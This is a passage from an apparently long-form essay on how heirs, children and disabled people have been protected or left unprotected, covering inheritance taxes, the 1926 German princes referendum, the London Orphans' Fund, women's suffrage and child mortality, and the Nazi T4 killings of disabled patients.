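Clark and Cummins attribute the gap to luck. What a person leaves depends partly on the family's underlying position, which changes slowly, and partly on chance, such as a bad investment or a long final illness. Because of chance, fathers and children differ more in wealth than in underlying position. Averaging over everyone with the same surname removes most of this effect. The data fit the higher figure, since the surnames that were richest in 1858–87 were still clearly richer than average in 1999–2012. The elasticity also hardly changed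 in the decades after 1945, when taxes on large incomes and inheritances were at their highest.

This is good evidence that rich families stayed ahead, but weaker evidence that their inheritances survived. A family that lost its land to estate duty might still have sent its children to good schools and introduced them to useful people, which could have helped them earn new money. A surname average also reflects anything else the group shares, such as a religion or a region. Even at an elasticity of 0.75, a family falls from 55 times the norm to 3.5 times in four generations, which leaves the great-great-grandchildren comfortable, but most of them unable to live as their ancestors did.

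### Why voters did not take more

A rich person has a much stronger reason to fight a levy than anyone else has to support it. In the five-voter example, the richest person loses 30, so spending any amount less than that on lawyers, newspapers and friendly politicians would be worthwhile if it defeated the levy. The other four gain 30 in total, but none of them gains more than 9, and each would prefer the others to pay for the campaign.

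The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory on this idea in 2008. As Scheve and Stasavage summarise it, elites who lose formal control of government have more reason to invest in informal power, such as lobbying, bribery and the means of violence. A new democracy may therefore change who votes without changing policy much.

Elites can also protect themselves through the constitution. In 1909 Britain's House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and large estates. The Lords passed it after an election, and an act of 1911 removed their power to block tax laws. The top rate of estate duty still stayed far below its post-war level until the First World War, so the veto cannot have been the only thing keeping it low.

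In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo argue that outgoing autocrats and their allies often write the constitution under which a democracy begins, and that such democracies redistribute less. In Chile, for example, Pinochet's 1980 constitution provided for unelected senators and required unusually large majorities to change important laws, and it stayed in force after he left the presidency in 1990.

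Albertus's earlier work on land reform shows that dictators could be more dangerous to landowners than voters. In Latin America since 1930, autocracies redistributed about 1% of all land in an average year, compared with about 0.38% in democracies. Albertus found that the outcome depended on whether a country's rulers had split from its landowners. After 1969, a military government in Peru that did not rely on the owners of the great estates for support broke up those estates. Landowners were safer under a government that included them, or in a democracy where they could obstruct reform in parliament and the courts.

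The theory that heirs avoid heavy taxes by buying influence is easy to overuse. If light taxes are themselves taken as proof that heirs bought influence, no evidence can count against the theory. Scheve and Stasavage point out that the richest 0.1% of American households owned about 10% of household wealth in the 1950s and 22% in 2012. If unequal wealth by itself makes a country an oligarchy, the United States was one in both periods, and the theory cannot explain why taxes on the rich were so much higher in the 1950s. They also note that the same redistributive policies are absent from countries where the rich have very different opportunities to buy influence.

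Owners of shares and bonds can also protect their wealth by moving it abroad. A government that depends on private investment may therefore avoid taxing them heavily, even if they never lobby. If this were the main protection, countries that restricted the movement of capital should have been able to tax inheritances more heavily, but Scheve and Stasavage found no evidence that these countries had higher top rates. Capital controls can be evaded, so this does not rule out some effect. However, large inheritances of land also survived, even though land cannot be moved abroad.

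People with a little property may defend large fortunes because the same law protects both. A shopkeeper may worry that a government able to seize a duke's estate could seize the shop next. This explanation is limited, because English probate records show that most people left almost nothing for the law to protect. But the records understate how many people identified with owners. Old people spend their savings, a jointly owned house can pass to a widow without probate, and many people with no property hope to have some one day.

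Inheritance taxes are also unpopular with people who will never pay them. In Britain fewer than 5% of deaths in 2022–23 led to a bill. One reason may be that people don't know how few estates are taxed. The economist Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues tested this in online experiments with Americans, reported in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015). They told a randomly chosen group that only about one person in a thousand was rich enough for their estate to pay the federal estate tax, and support for the tax doubled. Information about rising income inequality changed people's opinions of inequality but had little effect on the taxes they wanted.

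Part of the dislike therefore comes from a mistake about who pays. But voters have had a century to correct it, and opponents of the tax have another argument that does not depend on it. They say the dead person already paid tax on the money when earning it, so the same money is taxed twice. This argument appeals to the belief in equal treatment that Scheve and Stasavage found durable in peacetime. Sweden, which had one of the most equal distributions of income in the world, abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 under a Social Democratic government.

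### The German princes in 1926

In June 1926 Germans could vote to take the property of one group of heirs, their former ruling princes, without compensation. The revolution of 1918 had removed the princes from power, but the new republic did not immediately expropriate them, whereas Austria did expropriate its former emperor's family. The German states seized the princes' property and negotiated over how much of it was private. The princes claimed about 2.6 billion marks in total. In the small state of Mecklenburg-Strelitz, the disputed land made up 55% of the territory.

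The law favored the princes. The constitution of 1919 guaranteed property and required reasonable compensation when the state took it, and many judges were monarchists. In June 1925 Germany's highest civil court struck down a 1919 state law that had confiscated the lands of the dukes of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha. The family got back land and forest worth 37 million gold marks. A month later, parliament limited what ordinary savers could recover after the great inflation to at most a quarter of the pre-war value.

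The Communists proposed to expropriate the princes and give their land to farmers and tenants, their palaces to convalescents and homeless people, and their cash to disabled veterans and the families of dead soldiers. The Social Democrats reluctantly joined them because their members liked the idea. In March 1926, 12.5 million people signed a petition for a referendum, about three times as many as the law required. The two parties together had won only 10.6 million votes at the last election, which means that many of the signatures came from supporters of other parties.

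The princes' allies included the churches, large landowners, industrialists and the conservative parties, but they said little in defence of the princes themselves. The main conservative party warned that if voters broke the principle that property was sacred, the state would next take carpenters' workshops, greengrocers' shops and labourers' savings books. A Catholic bishop called signing the petition a grave sin against the commandment not to steal. But organisations of people who had lost their savings in the inflation recommended voting for expropriation. Some small owners evidently cared more about the law's past failure to protect them than about any protection it might give them in future.

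President Paul von Hindenburg, a former field marshal, raised the threshold by maintaining that the proposal conflicted with the constitution. The government agreed that it would need the support of half of all registered voters, or almost 20 million people, rather than a simple majority of those voting. Staying at home now had the same effect as voting no, so the opponents called for a boycott. The boycott practically abolished the secret ballot, because anyone who went to the polling station probably intended to vote yes. In the east, landowners threatened farm workers who took part. Opponents also held festivals with free beer on the day of the vote.

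In Germany's June 1926 referendum on expropriating the princes, about 14.5 million people voted for expropriation and fewer than 600,000 against. The proposal failed because turnout was only 39.3% (Weimarer Republik's historical timeline, *June 1926*). Nearly half of Berlin's electorate voted for it (Reuters report in Papers Past, *German Princes Retain Property*).

It is unclear whether the threshold saved the princes from a majority that wanted their property. About 79% of voters had taken part in the general election of December 1924. If turnout had been the same in the referendum and all the additional voters had voted no, expropriation would have received about 47% of the valid votes. But some people who would have voted yes stayed away out of fear, so an ordinary referendum might have gone either way. The princes depended on the threshold, the boycott and the intimidation, but also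 on many millions of people who were unwilling to take their property or did not care enough to vote.

The princes still lost something because of the threat. In October 1926 Prussia reached a settlement with the Hohenzollerns, the family of the former emperor, on better terms for the state than a 1925 draft. The family kept about 96,000 hectares, and the state took about 63,000 along with many palaces. Elsewhere too, the princes tended to keep the income-producing farmland and forests, while the states got buildings that were expensive to maintain.

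Much of this land was in the east, where the authorities in the Soviet zone of occupation confiscated every estate of more than 100 hectares in 1945, without compensation. No court could overrule them, and they did not need the support of landowners, churches or small savers. All the defences that had worked in 1926 depended on a government that had to respect judges and win elections.

### British farms in 2024–26

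The princes' allies succeeded partly by persuading small property owners, such as greengrocers, that they were in the same position as large ones. A recent British government, by contrast, tried to separate the two groups.

Since 1992, heirs had been able to inherit most working farms in Britain without paying inheritance tax. In October 2024 the Labour government announced that from April 2026 it would exempt only the first £1 million of farm and business property and tax the rest at 20%, half the normal rate. Farmers drove tractors into central London, and some Labour members of parliament from rural areas objected. In December 2025 the government raised the exemption to £2.5 million, which it expected to cut the number of farming estates paying more tax in the first year from 375 to 185.

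The concession was worth far more to a family farm than to a great estate. For a single owner, ignoring other allowances:

| Value of farm | Tax under the first plan | Tax under the revised plan | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 million | £400,000 | £100,000 | 75% |
| £20 million | £3.8 million | £3.5 million | 8% |

The protests had drawn attention to family farmers who said they would have to sell land to pay the bill. Once most of them were exempt, the owners of the largest estates had fewer sympathetic allies, as did better-off pensioners after the government restored the winter fuel payment to everyone else. Even so, the large estates still pay half the rate that applies to most other inheritances, and they can spread the payments over ten years without interest.

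In 1999 Britain's Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers from the House of Lords, and a bill introduced in 2024 set out to remove the rest, but neither measure took anyone's land. British heirs have therefore kept much of their property after losing the formal power that once protected it, which suggests that they no longer depended very heavily on that power.

### Whether heirs are a powerless group

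Many heirs are rentiers, people who live on returns from property. They are as dispensable as retirees in the limited sense that the work would continue without them. If a state took over a duke's farms, the tenants could go on farming them. But as long as the duke owns the land, he decides who rents it, and an heir to a bank decides who gets a loan. Heirs can also spend their wealth on defending it. The German princes paid for part of the campaign against the 1926 referendum on expropriating them, which poor pensioners could not have done.

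Small inheritances are therefore better evidence than large ones that societies protect people without power. A clerk who inherits a parent's house has no lobbyist and could not move the house abroad, yet usually keeps it. The clerk keeps it because millions of people are in the same position and most of them vote, and because rich owners want to keep the same laws.

Wealth also failed to protect people who, in their government's view, did not belong. During the campaign of 1926, the Nazi party proposed leaving the princes alone and expropriating Jewish immigrants who had arrived since August 1914. Hitler told his party that there were now no princes, only Germans. Once in power, the Nazis forced Jewish owners to sell their businesses for far less than they were worth, and from 1941 the state automatically took the remaining property of Jews it had deported abroad. The Nazis arrested Louis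 de Rothschild, one of the richest heirs in Europe, in Vienna in March 1938 and held him for about a year until he gave up his Austrian property. His similarly rich relatives in London kept their fortunes.

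## Parents and guardians as protectors of children

A five-year-old can inherit a bank but cannot run it, vote against a tax on it or hire a lawyer to defend it. Children can usually sue only through an adult, and in rich countries nobody depends on their work. Self-interest helps to sustain pensions because adults expect to grow old, but it does little for children because adults will never be children again. Children's claims therefore depend on advocates, people who use their own power to act for someone without it, as Bob does for his dog in Cohen's example.

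Parents and other relatives protect children at home by feeding them, housing them and sending them to school. They also protect them in public by using their votes, money or standing to influence what other people do, as some families of disabled patients did in Nazi Germany. A law that parents win can also protect children who have nobody to care for them.

### Orphans and stepchildren

If children depend on their relatives' care, those who lose their parents should do worse even in homes with enough money. Case, Paxson and Ableidinger (2004) tested this in *Orphans in Africa*, using 19 household surveys conducted in ten countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1992 and 2000. Orphans were less likely to be in school than other children of the same age and sex. Children who had lost both parents were the least likely to be in school, even though they did not live in systematically poorer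 homes.

Case and colleagues therefore compared orphans with the other children in the same household:

| Parent who has died | Average gap in school enrolment |
|---|---|
| Mother | 3.8 percentage points |
| Father | 4.9 points |
| Both | 15.2 points |

Only 66% of children aged 6 to 14 were in school in these surveys, so a gap of 15 points is very large. The gap was no smaller in richer households.

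Much of the gap disappeared once Case and colleagues took account of how the child was related to the head of the household. In Kenya in 1998, the gap fell from 10 points to half a point. In Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, the relationship explained between 30% and 60% of the gap. The head's own children were generally the most likely to go to school, followed closely by grandchildren and adopted children, then more distant relatives, and last children living with non-relatives. The order was the same among children who were not orphans.

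This pattern fits Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, which predicts that people will do more for closer genetic relatives. It also fits self-interest, since adults can expect more help in old age from their own children than from a cousin's.

Living parents seem to have helped their children even from a distance. Many African parents send children to live with someone else, so Case and colleagues could compare these fostered children with orphans who had the same kind of caregiver. Children who had lost both parents were 11 percentage points less likely to be in school than fostered children if they lived with grandparents or other relatives, and 16.5 percentage points less likely if they lived with non-relatives. A living parent can send money, choose a good foster home and complain if the child is not in class. But some parents had sent their children away to attend a better-placed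 school, which would exaggerate the difference.

The surveys did not measure children's health or ability, so some caregivers may have kept orphans at home because they expected them to gain less from school. Illness is an unlikely explanation. Most African children born with HIV died before the age of five, so if the virus were keeping orphans out of school, the gap should have been widest among the youngest pupils, but it was widest among those aged 12 to 14. The surveys also missed children in orphanages and on the street, who probably had the weakest advocates. In South Africa, Ardington found that a parent's death affected schooling for several reasons, of which relatedness was only one, and that families had not become systematically worse at coping as the number of orphans grew.

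Research on stepchildren is more contentious. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argue that stepparents are on average less devoted to children than genetic parents, and that killings show this most clearly. Their summary of the evidence, *The Cinderella effect* (2023), cites American figures that stepfathers beat to death 55.9 of every million children under five in their care each year, compared with 5.6 per million for genetic fathers. Even the higher rate is about one child in 18,000 a year, so almost no stepfathers do this.

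The philosopher David Buller objected that officials may be quicker to notice and record abuse when the suspect is a stepparent. Daly and Wilson (2023), in *Reply to David Buller*, answer that the papers Buller cites do not support this. Biased reporting would also explain recorded bruises better than recorded deaths, which are much harder to overlook. In three North American studies of abusive households with both stepchildren and children of the current couple, the stepchildren were the only victims in 38 of 42 homes, which suggests that the pattern is not simply due to stepfamilies containing more violent adults.

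The size of the effect is much less certain. Daly and Wilson estimated that British stepfathers killed young children at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. Nobes and colleagues (2019), in *Child Homicides by Stepparents*, repeated the study with newer homicide records and three population surveys, and found a risk about 16 times as high for young children. They found little or no extra risk for older children, particularly after allowing for killers whom officials had labelled stepfathers but who did not live with the child.

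Daly replied in *"Cinderella Effects" in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large* (2022) that the new analysis was useful but that earlier research had not greatly exaggerated the danger. Nobes (2023) answered that Daly had largely accepted the lower figures without admitting what they implied about the old ones. A sixteenfold difference is still very large, although part of it may be because stepfathers tend to be younger than other fathers. Living with an adult evidently does not guarantee a child an advocate, which is a problem for the law because it has to put some adult in charge of whatever a child owns.

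### Owning property that someone else manages

The law can separate owning property from controlling it, so even a baby can own a block of flats. Under guardianship, the child owns the property and an adult manages it. Under a trust, the trustee is the legal owner but must use the property for the child's benefit. In either case, the manager has to keep the child's money separate from their own, account for it, and compensate the child for any loss they cause by breaking the rules.

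The arrangement creates an obvious risk, because the person who controls the money is also the person best placed to hide its misuse. The owner may be too young to ask questions for fifteen years. Theft is not even necessary. A manager who charges 2% a year more than the work is worth will have taken about a quarter of the fund by then:

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

Relatives may be the most caring guardians, but they may also be next in line to inherit. In medieval England, when a child inherited land held under the ordinary tenure called socage, the guardian was the nearest relative who could not inherit it, and who therefore gained nothing if the child died. Heirs to land held by military service were less protected. Their lord became their guardian, kept the profits of the land until they came of age, and could sell the guardianship.

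### The London Orphans' Fund

The corporation that governed the City of London, the old centre of the capital, tried to protect children from dishonest guardians by becoming their guardian. According to Allen, in *The History and Antiquities of London, Westminster, Southwark, and Parts Adjacent* (1828), the lord mayor and aldermen took charge of the property and upbringing of freemen's orphans. Freemen were the citizens entitled to trade in the City, and a child whose father had died counted as an orphan even if the mother was alive. A City officer drew up an inventory of each dead freeman's estate, and a clerk took security for the children's shares.

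The City's Court of Orphans had strict rules for private individuals who handled a child's inheritance. According to AIM25, an online catalogue of London archives, set scales limited how much a funeral could cost and how much a guardian could deduct for a child's keep. Executors and guardians could borrow the inheritance until the child grew up, but they had to sign a bond promising to repay it. Volumes of these bonds survive in The London Archives' *Court of Orphans* collection. Increasingly, though, executors deposited the money in the City's own treasury, which paid 4% or 5% interest.

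The City used the orphans' money to cover its deficits. Sussman, Coffman and Stephenson (2020), in *Financing the Rebuilding of the City of London After the Great Fire*, explain that deposits stayed for an average of 14 years, so the City had little fear that the owners would soon want them back. The City could still keep this debt under control by limiting its spending, as it did in the 1650s, when it cut what it owed the orphans by 40%.

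The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed about 13,000 houses, along with the City's markets and most of its public buildings. The City had to pay for rebuilding while it was losing rent. Parliament gave it a tax on coal, but the money came in too slowly. In 1672 the City spent about £77,000 on rebuilding and received about £27,000 from the tax. It also spent at least £51,000 on turning the filthy Fleet ditch into a waterway with wharves, hoping to rent out the new space. Nobody rented the arches, and part of the site became a dump.

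From 1672 the City's interest bill was larger than its revenue, so it would have had to borrow even if it had stopped spending on everything else. It kept paying interest for eleven more years. Adults lent it money at falling rates, even though pamphlets had been complaining for decades about its use of the orphans' money. The City stopped paying interest in 1683, while the king's lawyers were trying to take away its charter.

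The City required an executor who borrowed an orphan's inheritance to give security, but it borrowed from the same children with only its reputation as security, and no higher guardian checked its accounts. When the City defaulted, it defaulted on adults as well as orphans, but an adult lender could have withdrawn their money in 1680, which a nine-year-old could not do.

In the late 1680s, about 1,400 orphans petitioned the lord mayor for more than £500,000 that they said the City owed them. The City said it had fully repaid everyone it owed £55 or less. This helped the poorest but took only about £10,700. History of Parliament's *London Orphans' Debt 1685-95* describes several attempts to settle the debt by law. One bill, in 1693, would have limited the City to £10,000 a year for its running costs and used everything else to repay its debts. The bill failed, with the Tories supporting the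 orphans and the Whigs supporting the City.

An act of 1694 finally required the City to set aside about £30,000 a year, just enough to pay 4% interest on its total debt of £747,000. The act never required the City to repay the principal, and spared it from selling large amounts of valuable land. Someone owed £1,000 would get £40 a year indefinitely. That year, the government was paying 8% to borrow from the new Bank of England. At that rate, £40 a year was worth only £500, and it was a poor substitute for a lump sum to someone who needed to buy tools or start a shop.

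The City had also paid for help with the act, giving 1,000 guineas to the Speaker of the House of Commons, Sir John Trevor, and 20 to the member who chaired the committee on the bill. The Commons expelled both men in 1695. The clerk of the House, who had accepted 200 guineas, kept his job. The *Orphans, London Act 1694* required better security from the officials who would collect the money, but they had to give that security to the City, which had defaulted.

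Many of the orphans were adults by this time, since anyone who was at least ten in 1683 had come of age by 1694. They could sign petitions and lobby members of parliament. Speculators had also bought some of the claims at a discount, and they wanted payment as much as the orphans did. Payments therefore resumed only after many of the orphans had grown up or had sold their claims to people with more influence.

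### Mothers with votes

Parents who can vote can use their votes to protect children who are too young to vote. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) studied what happened to children when American women gained the vote. Twenty-nine of the 48 states had given women at least a partial vote by the time the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. Miller therefore used a difference-in-differences design, as Scheve and Stasavage did for inheritance tax, to compare child deaths in states that had just enfranchised women and states that had not.

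Child mortality fell by 8–15% after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Local spending on public health rose suddenly and paid for campaigns that sent health workers door to door to teach hygiene. Many of the lessons were simple, such as boiling milk and washing hands, but they were based on recent discoveries about bacteria that most families had not yet put into practice.

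An earlier draft, Miller (2006), in *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, gives more detail on who survived. Deaths fell among children and teenagers aged 1 to 19, but not among adults, so the states were not simply becoming healthier places. The declines were in diseases that hygiene could help to prevent:

- meningitis deaths fell by 23%;
- diphtheria deaths fell by 24%;
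- deaths from diarrhoea among children under two fell by 11%.

The estimates for diphtheria and diarrhoea are less certain than the one for meningitis. Miller also found no improvement for babies under one, which he attributed to poor care at childbirth. That explanation is only partial, because diarrhoea killed many babies months after birth.

Women's votes probably reduced child deaths, although by Miller's estimate they account for only about a tenth of the huge fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930. Another possible explanation is that states that cared more about children were quicker both to enfranchise women and to spend money on health. But Miller found no sign that the effect on child deaths was different in the twelve states that had neither passed a suffrage law nor approved the amendment, and so had women's suffrage imposed on them by the rest of the country. Deaths also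 had not started to fall unusually fast just before women gained the vote.

In 1921, before politicians knew how women would vote, Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which funded health care for mothers and young children. It did so partly because members feared that women would otherwise punish them at the next election. Over the next seven years, the programme's staff visited more than three million homes. By the end of the decade it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the programme end in 1929. Doctors' organisations had lobbied against it, but members of Congress evidently also feared its advocates less than before.

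Later research found gains in schooling too. Economists compared people who were still of school age when their state enfranchised women with people from the same state who had already left school. The younger group stayed in education longer, and the gains were concentrated among disadvantaged children, especially black children and white children in the South. Southern states still kept most black women from voting, so any gains for those women's children came from other women's votes.

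Women in office may have a similar effect. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) followed 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015. Deaths of children under five fell after a municipality elected a female mayor, and when women's share of seats in the state legislature or the lower house of Congress reached 20%. Municipalities may elect women while changing in other ways, so the evidence is weaker than in the American case, where the timing was partly outside the states' control.

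All of this depended on adults with votes caring about the children, who had no power themselves. Some of those voters had no children, so general sympathy for dependants may have mattered as well as family ties. The hygiene campaigns also helped children whose parents were careless or dead, because the health workers visited their homes too.

### Protection that also suits adult workers

Adults may protect children partly out of self-interest. Zilibotti and Doepke (2005), in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, explain child labour laws by who gains and loses from them. Children compete with unskilled adults for work, so banning child labour can raise adult wages. A ban hurts employers whose machines or land are most productive with cheap child workers, and parents who need their children's earnings.

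Suppose a ban on child labour would raise the wages of an adult who earns 100 by 10%. A worker whose children earn 5 would come out 5 ahead and support the ban, while a worker whose children earn 30 would come out 20 behind and oppose it. Neither has to care about children in general to take that position.

The theory can explain why similar countries might have very different child labour laws. Where children are allowed to work, parents have an incentive to have many children, and then depend on their earnings and oppose a ban. Where the law forbids child labour, parents tend to have fewer children and educate them, and they want to keep the ban because it protects their own wages. Either situation can last, but new technology can lead a country to ban child labour if it raises the wages of skilled workers. More parents then choose small families and schooling, until enough of them favour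 a ban.

Britain's early factory laws fit part of this account. In the 1830s adult cotton spinners campaigned for shorter hours for children. Many hoped this would shorten their own working day too, because the mills could not easily run without child assistants. But some clergymen and landowners, who did not compete with children for jobs, also supported the campaign, and its speeches were mostly about exhausted and injured children. In some countries, child labour began to decline before any law restricted it, as families became richer and technology changed.

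If rivalry for jobs between adults and children is important, well-meant pressure from abroad can backfire. *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2009) argues that boycotts of goods made by children can reduce support for a ban in the countries that produce those goods. A boycott may push children out of export factories and into work on family farms, where they no longer compete with adult factory workers. Those adults then lose their selfish reason to want a ban, even though the children are still working.

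A child labour law is therefore poor evidence of altruism on its own, because people might vote for it either to help children or to avoid competing with them. Free schools are better evidence, since taxpayers pay for them, although employers may want educated workers. Protection for children whose work threatens nobody's wages is also better evidence. The main American child labour law, passed in 1938, set a general minimum age of 16 for factory work but let parents employ their own children on the family farm at any age.

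## The killing of disabled patients in Nazi Germany

In 1940 the German government began killing patients in psychiatric hospitals and homes for disabled people, mainly because they could not do useful work. Many of the patients had parents, brothers or sisters, and some had legal guardians, so the killings are a test of whether advocates can protect people whom a government regards as a waste of food. By August 1941 the central programme had gassed 70,273 people. Hitler then halted it, three weeks after a bishop denounced it in a sermon, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other methods until the end of the war.

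Hitler had raised the idea in public long before, telling the Nazi party's 1929 rally that killing several hundred thousand of the weakest would strengthen the German race (Weindling, *The Need to Name*). Later propaganda emphasised what patients cost. A slide from a Hitler Youth filmstrip, which appears with an overview by Hohendorf (2016), lists the cost of keeping one patient for 16 years as 35,000 Reichsmarks, or about 6 marks a day. The killing programme's own statisticians later assumed a daily cost of only 3.50 marks.

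### How the programme worked

Bremer (2024) describes how the killings were authorised and organised in *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer*, a dissertation about young patients at an institution in what is now Saxony-Anhalt. In October 1939 Hitler signed a letter authorising the killings and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The letter was not a law, so killing a patient was still murder under the German criminal code. A special office ran the programme in secret behind four front organisations, including a patient transport company. Historians call the programme T4, after the office's address, Tiergartenstraße 4 in Berlin.

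That same month the Interior Ministry began sending institutions a form to fill in for certain patients. These included people with schizophrenia, epilepsy or "feeble-mindedness", people who had spent at least five years in an institution, people who had committed crimes, and people who were not of German descent. Institutions had to report what work each patient could do and whether anyone visited regularly. Clerks sent copies of each form to three of the programme's 42 medical reviewers, who marked a red plus sign for death or a blue minus sign for life without seeing the patient or the medical file.

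At first, staff at the institutions did not know what the forms were for. Many understated the abilities of patients who worked well because they wanted to keep them, and those patients were selected to be killed as a result.

Buses took the selected patients away, often to a transit institution first, which made them harder for relatives to trace. At six killing centres, staff gassed them with carbon monoxide and then sent each family a letter with a false cause of death. The largest centre was Hartheim, near Linz in Austria, where staff killed more than 18,000 people in 1940 and 1941, according to Schloss Hartheim's *The Project*. The statisticians who recorded the total of 70,273 also worked out what the killings had saved, on the assumption that each victim would otherwise have lived for another ten years of 360 days:

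70,273 × 3.50 × 360 × 10 ≈ 885 million marks

### Who was more likely to survive

In the early 1990s, about 30,000 of the victims' medical files were found in the archive of the former East German secret police. A research team based in Heidelberg examined a random sample of 3,000 and found that the ability to work had mattered most in determining who was killed. *Exclusion of adults*, on the website of the Berlin memorial to the victims, likewise says that patients who could work productively and independently had the best chance of surviving, while those who could only do simple jobs, such as gluing bags or weaving mats, were in great danger. Most of the victims were women, and the institutions rated women's capacity for work lower than men's. Whether an illness was hereditary made no difference in practice, although the regime had spent years warning Germans about hereditary disease.

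From the spring of 1940, the regime collected Jewish patients in separate institutions and killed them because they were Jewish, regardless of their ability to work.

Bremer asked whether the same criteria applied to children and adolescents. The dissertation compares the files of 232 patients aged up to 21 whom T4 took from Uchtspringe and killed with the files of 110 who were still alive when the last T4 transport left there in July 1941. Staff rarely assessed the work of children under about ten. Among the older patients, the two groups had very different records:

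| Staff's assessment of the patient's work | Victims (179) | Survivors (84) |
|---|---|---|
| Good or fairly good | 28% | 67% |
| Patient did no work | 49% | 8% |

The rest had poor ratings or none. These percentages do not give any patient's chance of dying, because they come from two separate collections of files, but they do allow a comparison of the odds. By this measure, the odds of dying in the gas chambers were about 14 times as high for a young person who did no work as for one whose work was good or fairly good:

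(88 ÷ 7) ÷ (50 ÷ 56) ≈ 14

The exact figure is uncertain because many files are missing or too mouldy to read, and the survivors include only seven people who did no work. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

For younger children, staff judged whether the child could learn, which Bremer interprets as a forecast of whether the child would ever be able to work. They had called 53% of the youngest victims uneducable, compared with 27% of the survivors of the same age. These figures understate the difference, because the survivors include five girls under six whom staff had called uneducable and who died later in 1941, in the building where doctors at Uchtspringe were killing children. Staff had called only two of the other 21 young survivors uneducable.

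Some patients lived and worked with foster families on nearby farms. Among patients aged 16 to 21, 47% of the survivors had such a placement, compared with 7% of the victims. These placements may have protected patients partly by keeping them out of the staff's sight, but only fairly capable workers got them.

Some patients who worked well were still killed. T4 killed ten young people whom staff had described as educable and fairly good workers or better, and Bremer could find no reason for it. Three good workers diagnosed with psychopathy probably died because staff thought them disruptive.

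Being useful evidently protected people under the T4 killing programme, whereas a pensioner in an ordinary state does not need to be useful. But even T4's organisers made concessions to people's fear of becoming useless. They could at first exempt patients who were wounded in war or whose illness came from old age. Any soldier could be wounded and almost anyone could grow old, so killing these patients would probably have alarmed far more people than killing those disabled from birth.

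### What relatives could do

Patients who had lost touch with their families over many years in institutions were at particular risk, according to *Family members*, another account on the memorial's website. Relatives who were still in contact sometimes saved a patient by arranging a last-minute discharge, protesting to the head of the institution or petitioning a government office. Their success depended mainly on the attitude of the directors and officials they approached.

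The files from Uchtspringe suggest that having parents was not enough to protect a child. Before entering the institution, 31% of the young victims had been living with their parents, compared with 18% of the survivors. The previous address is missing for more than a fifth of the patients, and it does not show whether parents kept visiting. One possible explanation is that parents who had cared for a child at home turned to the institution only when the child needed a great deal of care, which would also have made the child more likely to be killed.

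The best evidence on relatives comes from Württemberg in south-western Germany, where the first killing centre, Grafeneck, began operating in January 1940. *Der Umgang mit Angehörigen der Opfer der Aktion „T4“ durch die NS-Behörden* (Schmidt-Michel and Müller, 2018) draws on official orders, letters from families and statements that psychiatrists wrote for the French occupation authorities in 1945. By mid-1940 so many families had received death notices from Grafeneck that people in the region were beginning to understand what happened there. Many families tried to bring their relatives home.

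On 9 September 1940 the Württemberg Interior Ministry forbade institutions to discharge or transfer patients without its permission. It also told them to apply for retroactive permission for everyone they had discharged or transferred since 1 August, which suggests that many patients had been getting out. When relatives asked questions, institutions had to refer them to the ministry. One doctor recalled that officials there sent the relatives on to Berlin or threatened them with the Gestapo.

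Some relatives asked about a patient's discharge only days too late. On 25 May 1940 a local official wrote to the Weissenau institution to ask when it would discharge Friedrich Stephan, the official's brother-in-law, who worked there all week and often without help. The institution replied that it had been considering a trial discharge but had put Stephan on a transport the day before. He died at Grafeneck on 27 May. Being a capable worker with a relative in public office did not save him.

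Other patients did escape. Doctors at Emmendingen in Baden secretly told families to collect their relatives, and let some patients go home for the day when a bus was due. Church-run homes sent many patients home and falsified diagnoses, although most of their residents still ended up in state institutions. A doctor at Zwiefalten noticed that senior Nazis somehow got their own mentally ill relatives to safety. These accounts come from doctors who wrote them when they might have faced prosecution, so they had good reason to emphasise rescues. Schmidt-Michel and Müller point out that the ministry also let directors hold back a few patients who were especially useful workers from each transport. Directors who did this saved those patients but also helped to decide who would die.

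Families had more success keeping people out of institutions. The T4 forms covered only patients who were already there, so a sick person who stayed at home was much safer. Admissions to Weissenau, not counting mass transfers, fell from 137 in the first half of 1940 to 86 in the second. The total for 1941 was 158, compared with nearly 260 a year between 1933 and 1938. The war may explain some of the drop, but it came suddenly, in the months when the killings became widely known. The head of a university clinic complained that families were taking home even patients whom doctors considered dangerous. In January 1942, the Interior Ministry in Berlin asked institutions across Germany to explain why admissions had fallen.

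A separate programme targeted disabled children who lived at home. From August 1939 doctors and midwives had to report babies and small children with conditions such as Down's syndrome, hydrocephalus or missing limbs. Officials told the parents of selected children that special wards offered new treatments, and threatened to take custody away from parents who refused. Staff on these wards killed the children with sedatives and starvation. Even when the state could not deceive parents, it could therefore take away their legal power to protect their child.

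Legal guardians had a clearer right to object. In 1940 Lothar Kreyssig, a guardianship judge in Brandenburg, noticed that an unusual number of his wards were dying. He complained to the justice minister, accused one of the programme's leaders of murder and forbade institutions to move his wards without his consent. The minister showed him a copy of Hitler's letter. Kreyssig replied that the letter could not make the killings lawful, and the ministry forced him out of his post. In April 1941 the ministry told Germany's most senior judges and prosecutors about the programme and instructed them to forward any complaints to Berlin. The killings were illegal throughout, but no court would enforce the law against them.

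### Whether families consented

The historian Götz Aly argued in *Die Belasteten* (2013) that the victims' relatives had tacitly consented to the killings. An older survey gives this view some support. In 1920 Ewald Meltzer, who ran a home for disabled children in Saxony, asked their parents whether they would agree to a painless death for their child if experts had found the child's condition incurable. Of the 162 who replied, 119 said yes. Some added that they would rather not know about it. Meltzer opposed such killings and had not expected this answer.

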